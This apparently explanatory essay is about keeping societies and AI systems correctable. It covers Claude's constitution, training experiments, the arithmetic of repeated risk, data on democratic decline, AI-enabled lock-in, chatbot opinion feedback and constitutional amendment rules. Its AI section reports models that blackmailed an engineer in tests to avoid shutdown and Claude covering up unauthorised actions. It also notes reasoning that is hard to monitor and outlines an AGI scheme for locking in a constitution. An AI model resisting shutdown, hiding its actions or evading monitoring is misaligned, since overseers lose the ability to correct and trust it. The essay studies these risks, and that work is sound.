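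Publishing the document partly checks Anthropic's ability to change it in secret. thezvi argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic can no longer change it quietly, because future models will learn about the original from their training data. Publication could also make an honest correction less effective, if models kept learning the old text alongside the new one.

### Can training instil such an aim?

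An AI system doesn't acquire an aim just because its developer writes it down. Anthropic's researchers have tested models in fictional situations where the models could do something seriously wrong to achieve a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The blackmail test is relevant to correction because a model that resists shutdown may also resist other attempts to change it.

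In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar situations in which an assistant behaved well. Its average rate of misconduct on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when they chose examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

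The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. These were much less like the tests, because the model wasn't the one tempted to misbehave. Training on them still reduced misconduct as much as the largest set of test-like examples did, with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution, the rate of misconduct rose to 19%.

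In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Such improvements also lasted through later training.

These results are some evidence that a model can learn a broad aim more easily from explanations than from a list of correct actions. However, Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may memorise the constitution without adopting its values. Their tests also measured whether models avoided obvious wrongdoing, so a model could pass all of them and still be bad at recognising a good reason to change its values.

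Later evidence from the same company is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who were reporting the methods that had worked best. They also found that the gains from training directly on test-like cases did not carry over to their broader audits.

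Checking what a model has learned is also becoming harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read what it does write may miss more of what it is thinking. Some AI systems, including Claude, have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic's interpretability researchers are therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

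Such checks matter more for a process objective than for many fixed goals. If engineers give a medical system the wrong fixed goal, doctors may notice bad advice within weeks. But a system that has not learned to accept correction might behave well for years, until somebody tries to change one of its values.

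## Can a self-correcting society keep its capacity for correction?

In March 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. The government had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers lined the building. But parliament gave away its power to change the law through the constitution's own procedure for amendments, with the required two-thirds majority.

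A society that is free to change everything can also change the rules that let its members notice mistakes, argue about them and replace their leaders. If it forbids changes to those rules, it can't correct any mistakes in them. MacAskill counts stability among the conditions of a viatopia, but arrangements stable enough to prevent a dictator from removing these rules might also prevent reformers from improving them.

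Voters may give up the capacity for correction without realising it. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) describes a 2010 referendum in which the Turkish government put 26 constitutional amendments to voters as a single package. Most were reforms that few people opposed, such as collective bargaining for civil servants, but several made it easier for the government to fill the courts with loyalists. Many supporters of democracy judged the amendments one by one, found more good than bad, and voted for the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". Opponents considered the package alongside the government's earlier appointments and thought it might do irreversible damage.

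### The arithmetic of repeated risk

Suppose a society has a 1% chance each century of permanently losing its capacity for correction. The chance that it still has this capacity after 100 centuries is 0.99^100, or about 37%. After 1,000 centuries the chance is about 1 in 23,000, and it keeps falling towards zero. The table compares this with two societies that start with a higher risk but reduce it.

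| Risk of permanent loss | Chance of no loss after 1 century | After 100 centuries | After 10,000 centuries | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every century | 99% | 37% | Almost 0 | 0 |
| 10%, then a half, a third, a quarter of that, and so on | 90% | 59% | 37% | 0 |
| 10%, halving every century | 90% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Reducing the risk every century isn't enough if it falls too slowly. The long-run chance stays above zero only if the risks for all future centuries add up to a finite total and no single century's risk is 100%. When the risk halves each century, the sum 10% + 5% + 2.5% and so on never exceeds 20%. In the middle row, the sum 10% + 5% + 3.3% + 2.5% and so on grows very slowly but eventually passes any number.

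It is hard to think of anything that would keep halving a political risk for ever. If the risk fell to one in 10,000 per century and stayed there, the society would have an even chance of losing its capacity for correction within about the next 700,000 years. That is far longer than recorded history, but much shorter than the billion years MacAskill thinks our species may last. To have a 90% chance of keeping its capacity for a billion years, the society would need a constant risk of no more than about one in 95 million per century.

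This arithmetic supports the case of people who think they have already found a good arrangement and want to make it permanent, because a society that stays open to change could also change for the worse. MacAskill states their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, where he asks whether you would want to risk a fascist regime taking over at some point. People with decent values could conclude that it would be reckless not to lock those values in.

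Suppose a society can either lock in a settlement worth 0.6 or stay open. Staying open will be worth 0.9 if the society keeps its capacity for correction and 0.1 if it loses it. Staying open is then better only if the chance of keeping the capacity is above 62.5%. If the risk of losing it starts at 10% per century and halves every century, the chance stays above this threshold. With a constant risk of 1% per century, the chance falls below the threshold after about 4,700 years.

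But the settlers are estimating the 0.6 themselves, and people in 1800 would have given their own institutions a high score too. The settlers' arrangement could also collapse, so the same arithmetic applies to it unless they can make it almost impossible to overturn. If they know how to do that, they could protect free debate and elections in the same way. They could also stay open to correction for a few thousand years and settle afterwards, which is roughly the proposal known as the long reflection.

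The calculation would be very different if societies could regain the capacity for correction after losing it. Suppose a society with the capacity has a 1% chance of losing it each century and, once it is lost, a 20% chance of regaining it each century. In the long run, the society would have the capacity about 95% of the time (0.20 ÷ 0.21).

### How often countries lose and regain democracy

Societies make many of their corrections through elections, courts and a free press, although a democracy can ignore its mistakes for decades and an autocrat sometimes corrects one. Researchers have long measured these institutions. V-Dem, an institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts to rate countries on hundreds of features of democracy. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses these ratings to count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. It finds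 18 countries becoming more democratic and 44 less so. A country joins either group if small yearly changes in its electoral democracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, add up to more than 0.1.

Of the 44 countries in decline, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those are no longer democracies. Democracy in the average country has fallen back to its 1995 level, but for the average person it has fallen back to its 1978 level, because several very populous countries have declined.

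These governments attack people's ability to notice mistakes more often than they attack elections. Media censorship has worsened substantially in 32 of the 44 countries and repression of civic groups in 30, while elections have become less free and fair in 20. In the United States, election ratings held steady in 2025, but the rating for Congress's power to restrain the president fell by a third.

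*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) identifies 98 democratic turnarounds in 65 countries between 1900 and 2022. A turnaround is a substantial decline in democracy followed within about five years by a substantial improvement that is partly a reaction to the decline. In Zambia, for example, a government that had restricted speech and assembly lost the 2021 election to an opposition that had organised in response. About 48% of all declines turned around, as did 70% of those in the last thirty years, and 93% of turnarounds restored or exceeded the earlier level of democracy. The version published in the journal *Democratization* in 2025 revises these percentages to 52%, 73% and 90%.

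However, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) point out in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* that about half of the recoveries to the earlier level began and ended in countries that weren't democracies. A dictatorship that becomes harsher and then relaxes can count as a recovery. They looked instead at countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994. Nearly 90% failed to hold their restored level of democracy for five years. The two that held it, Mali and Malawi, stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

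Somer and McCoy count only countries where elected governments have gradually eroded democracy. Of 25 such countries since 1990, four have regained their original level of democracy, and only Sri Lanka has held it for more than five years. This success is doubtful, since Bianchi and colleagues use Sri Lanka to illustrate how hard it is to repair a democracy. In 2015 its voters elected a president who promised to limit the powers of his own office, but three years later he dismissed the prime minister and tried to replace him with the man he had defeated for the presidency.

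The high and low rates are compatible because countries often regain some freedom within a few years but seldom regain all of it and keep it. Bianchi and colleagues also suspect that each authoritarian period may make the next recovery less likely. If so, the 95% in the earlier example is too optimistic, because that figure holds only if the chance of recovery never falls.

None of these studies can show that a loss is permanent, since they cover only about 125 years. So far, even the most secure autocracies have usually weakened eventually, when their rulers died, lost wars, ran out of money or made bad mistakes. West Germans, for example, regained free elections after other countries defeated Hitler's regime.

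### How AI could make a loss permanent

MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that advanced AI could remove most of these sources of change. A dictator's death can bring change, for example, but a digital mind would not age. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI system to imitate him closely, and then filling the government, police and army with copies.

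Regimes also change because children don't fully share their parents' values. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems with preferences chosen by their designers, and parents might one day choose the preferences of biological children too. A dictator could then do without surveillance by ensuring that the whole population sincerely supported the regime. In a democracy, if moral progress depends partly on new people growing up with fresh views, a generation that designs its successors to agree with it might unintentionally end that progress.

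Adults might also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot could edit his brain so that no evidence would ever shake his faith, and neighbours might press one another to prove their loyalty by doing the same.

New inventions and foreign rivals have unseated many rulers. But a civilisation may eventually discover nearly every useful technology, and a world government would have no foreign rivals. Even among many independent powers, the balance of power could stop changing if defending a star system were far easier than attacking one, because each power could keep whatever it had claimed first.

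MacAskill takes his most detailed mechanism from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who explain how a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely:

1. Engineers train an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. The government gives it the means to do so, for example by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI about unclear cases.
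3. Engineers store copies of the AGI in many places, so that nobody can destroy them all.
4. As the working systems learn and change, engineers reload the original to check that the newer ones still have the same goal.

The last step, reloading the original AGI, has no precedent. Judges today interpret old constitutions in ways their drafters might reject. MacAskill compares reloading the AGI to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant.

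Several steps could fail. Engineers still have trouble checking what goal a model has learned, and the drafters of a constitution can't foresee every situation. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so its control wouldn't last for ever, though that wouldn't help anyone living under it before then. MacAskill isn't certain that lock-in will happen. He expects events this century to reduce the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, by about a third.

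People might also give up control voluntarily, by letting AI systems make more and more of their decisions. Whether a society can still correct itself then depends more on whether people can take those decisions back than on whether an AI governs the society or only completes tasks, such as driving a car. A city that uses self-driving cars can return to human drivers while enough people still know how to drive. But a country might hand over its tax office, courts and army as a series of separate tasks, and later find that nobody can run them or check the results.

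### Chatbots that repeat people's opinions

A society could also become worse at noticing mistakes without anyone seizing or surrendering power, as happened on Le Guin's Anarres. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that chatbots could have this effect because they learn people's opinions and repeat them back, which might stop values from changing. Qiu's earlier *ProgressGym* tested whether AI systems could keep up with changing values.

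The problem starts with double counting. Suppose a thousand people guess how many sweets are in a jar, and a chatbot tells each of them the average. Someone who guessed 500 treats the average as independent evidence, although her own guess is part of it. She becomes more confident and reports her revised guess to the chatbot, which gives it more weight because of that confidence. After many rounds, everyone is certain of a number that depends mostly on the early guesses.

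In the researchers' mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's opinion as much as one's own. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1, the group eventually finds the truth. If it is above 1, the group certainly will not, even though its members keep making fresh observations. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to keep the group from the truth. The researchers acknowledge that people may trust the average less as the group grows, and that fact-checking or an AI's independent knowledge could pull the group back towards the truth.

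They also ran simulations with 100 agents, each played by a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, for example on whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. In each round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had learned its views from them. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the range. But the agents could learn only from the authority, and the experimenters had told them how much to trust it, whereas real people also read, argue with friends and see what happens in the world.

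To study real people, the team analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They arranged concepts from these conversations in a tree, with general categories dividing into narrower ones. They counted users' messages as diverse if two concepts picked at random from them usually came from distant branches. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

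The researchers expected each new version of GPT to have learned from more recent human opinions. They therefore looked for a sudden change in the trend in diversity when the website switched versions, since other influences usually change more smoothly. On their main measure, diversity turned downward after all three switches they could examine. They also analysed the most active 1% of users in six ways. All six analyses associated the switches with lower diversity, but only two results were statistically significant.

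Over the whole period, however, the diversity of these concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers don't know why the drops occurred and call the evidence early-stage. A new version might be better at certain political writing tasks, so that more people asked for those and the messages became more alike. The study also measured what people wrote about, not their beliefs, so people who asked about the same election would look uniform even if they disagreed about the candidates. Qiu and colleagues want AI companies to run randomised trials, which could separate the effect of retraining on users' opinions from these other explanations.

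### Rules that expire

A society that can't prevent every bad decision can at least make its decisions temporary. Thomas Jefferson based his proposed 19-year limit on every law on mortality tables, which suggested that half of all living adults would be dead within that time. He considered the objection that a new generation could simply repeal laws it disliked, but replied that factions and bribery make repeal difficult even when a majority wants it. Automatic expiry shifts the burden of winning a vote from a law's opponents to its supporters.

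A term of 19 or 20 years may be too long during a rapid transition to advanced AI. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that a law could instead lapse after computers had done a certain amount of computation. If AI systems did decades' worth of research in a year, the law would come up for review much sooner.

Expiry dates also endanger good rules. Suppose legislators vote every 20 years on whether to renew each law, and renew a good law 95% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time. After a century, the good law has about a 77% chance of still being in force and the bad one about 33%. After a thousand years, the good law's chance is only about 8%, unless legislators have passed it again. An expiry date can even remove a means of correction, as happened with the special prosecutors that the US Congress created in 1978 to investigate senior officials. Congress set a time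 limit on the law, let it lapse in 1992, revived it in 1994 and let it lapse for good in 1999, by which time the prosecutors had angered both parties.

Madison warned Jefferson that as the expiry date approached, people would fight over property rights that depended on the old laws, and that a country might be left with no government if nobody agreed on a new one. Intelsat's members avoided such a gap by keeping their interim agreements in force until the definitive ones were ready. They later changed the definitive arrangement too, turning the organisation into a private company in 2001.

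An expiry date helps only if the people who vote on renewal are free to refuse. The Enabling Act was due to lapse after four years. By then Hitler had banned every party but his own, and a parliament of his supporters renewed the act in 1937 and 1939. In 1943 he extended it by decree.

### Dividing power

Renewal votes are more likely to be free if no single group controls the legislature, the courts and the army. Divided power also makes it harder for any one person to abolish elections. This is why MacAskill proposes spreading control of AI among several companies, branches of government and countries.

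But the power to block bad changes can also be used to block good ones. In the eighteenth century, any member of the Polish-Lithuanian parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. This veto protected the nobility from a king who might become too powerful, but it also prevented reforms that the country needed to defend itself, and Russia and Prussia bribed members to use it. Parliament abolished the veto in 1791, but by 1795 Poland-Lithuania's neighbours had divided up the whole country.

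Modern Poland has had a similar problem with its courts. Bianchi and colleagues describe how the Law and Justice party filled the Constitutional Tribunal with its supporters after winning power in 2015. When the party lost in 2023, the tribunal obstructed the new government's efforts to free the public media from political control, and a president allied with the party tried to stop the government's bills to reform the tribunal. Both the tribunal and the presidential veto were designed to protect against abuse of power. The new government could obey the rules and leave much of the damage in place, or break them and set a precedent for the next government to do the same.

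Opponents can also weaken a protection by using it too early. Somer and McCoy write that Venezuela's opposition boycotted the 2005 legislative elections because it distrusted the voting. The boycott helped Hugo Chávez's party take complete control of the legislature and then the Supreme Court.

Dividing power between countries raises a further difficulty. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* objects that MacAskill's plan to keep the future open requires a central power strong enough to halt change for a time and limit competition between values. Without such a power, the most aggressive group might take over while everyone else was still reflecting, but the central power could also lock in its own values.

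### Fixing the method

A society could also make its procedure for change hard to alter while leaving the results open. The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 to write the US Constitution did this in their own meetings. They could reopen questions they had already voted on, and they refused to record how each delegate voted. George Mason of Virginia argued that such a record would make it harder for people to change their minds.

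The delegates who wrote the US Constitution didn't have to foresee what later generations would want, because it can be amended if two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states agree. Amendments have since abolished slavery, given women the vote and limited presidents to two terms. MacAskill's imagined world convention, which would begin with a one-year constitution, applies the same idea to all of humanity.

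Even a procedure that looks neutral can favour some results. In 1860, slavery was legal in 15 of the 33 US states. Because three-quarters of the states must ratify a constitutional amendment, its opponents would have needed 45 free states to outvote those 15. The amendment abolishing slavery was ratified in 1865, after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. Today any 13 states can block an amendment, and the 13 least populous contain less than 5% of the population.

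The delegates had bypassed a stricter rule. The Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, required all 13 states to agree to any amendment. The delegates wrote the new Constitution to take effect once nine states had ratified it, and only among the states that had. If they had followed the old method, Rhode Island alone could have stopped them.

A majority can also use an open procedure to rule out future changes on a particular subject. In 1861, hoping to prevent civil war, the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Several states ratified it before the war made it irrelevant.

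### A rule that amends itself

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross doubted that a rule for amending a constitution could be used to change itself. In 1939, about 92% of the Danes who voted supported a new constitution. It failed because the rules required support from 45% of the whole electorate, and only 44.5% voted for it. A second attempt succeeded in 1953, and the new constitution lowered the requirement to 40%.

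The new requirement seems to get its authority from the old one. But it allows a change with 40% support, which the old one forbids, so the argument's conclusion contradicts its premise. Ross's solution was an unwritten higher rule that people should obey the authority the constitution sets up until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. No legal procedure could change this rule. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that there is no contradiction, because the old requirement applied before the change and the new one after it.

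Hart's answer works for Denmark, but neither philosopher's solution protects the capacity for correction. If an authority may name any successor, it may name a dictator. And if nobody could change an amendment rule, the Danes would have had to keep the 45% requirement forever.

After the Second World War, West Germany tried to protect democracy without making every rule permanent. Its constitution lets two-thirds of both houses of parliament change most provisions but forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. The ban doesn't explicitly protect itself, so somebody could propose repealing it first and abolishing democracy afterwards. Most German lawyers think the ban implicitly forbids this. A separate article allows the German people to replace the whole constitution by a free decision. This leaves a way to correct even the permanent parts, but somebody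 would have to judge whether the decision was free.

Delegates to the talks on space resources could combine these protections. They might let each allocation lapse after 20 years, but make it much harder to repeal a rule that no country may control more than half of the world's launch capacity. This limit would keep any one owner from becoming strong enough to ignore a vote against renewal. But it might also prevent the country with the best rockets from building enough of them to deflect an asteroid.
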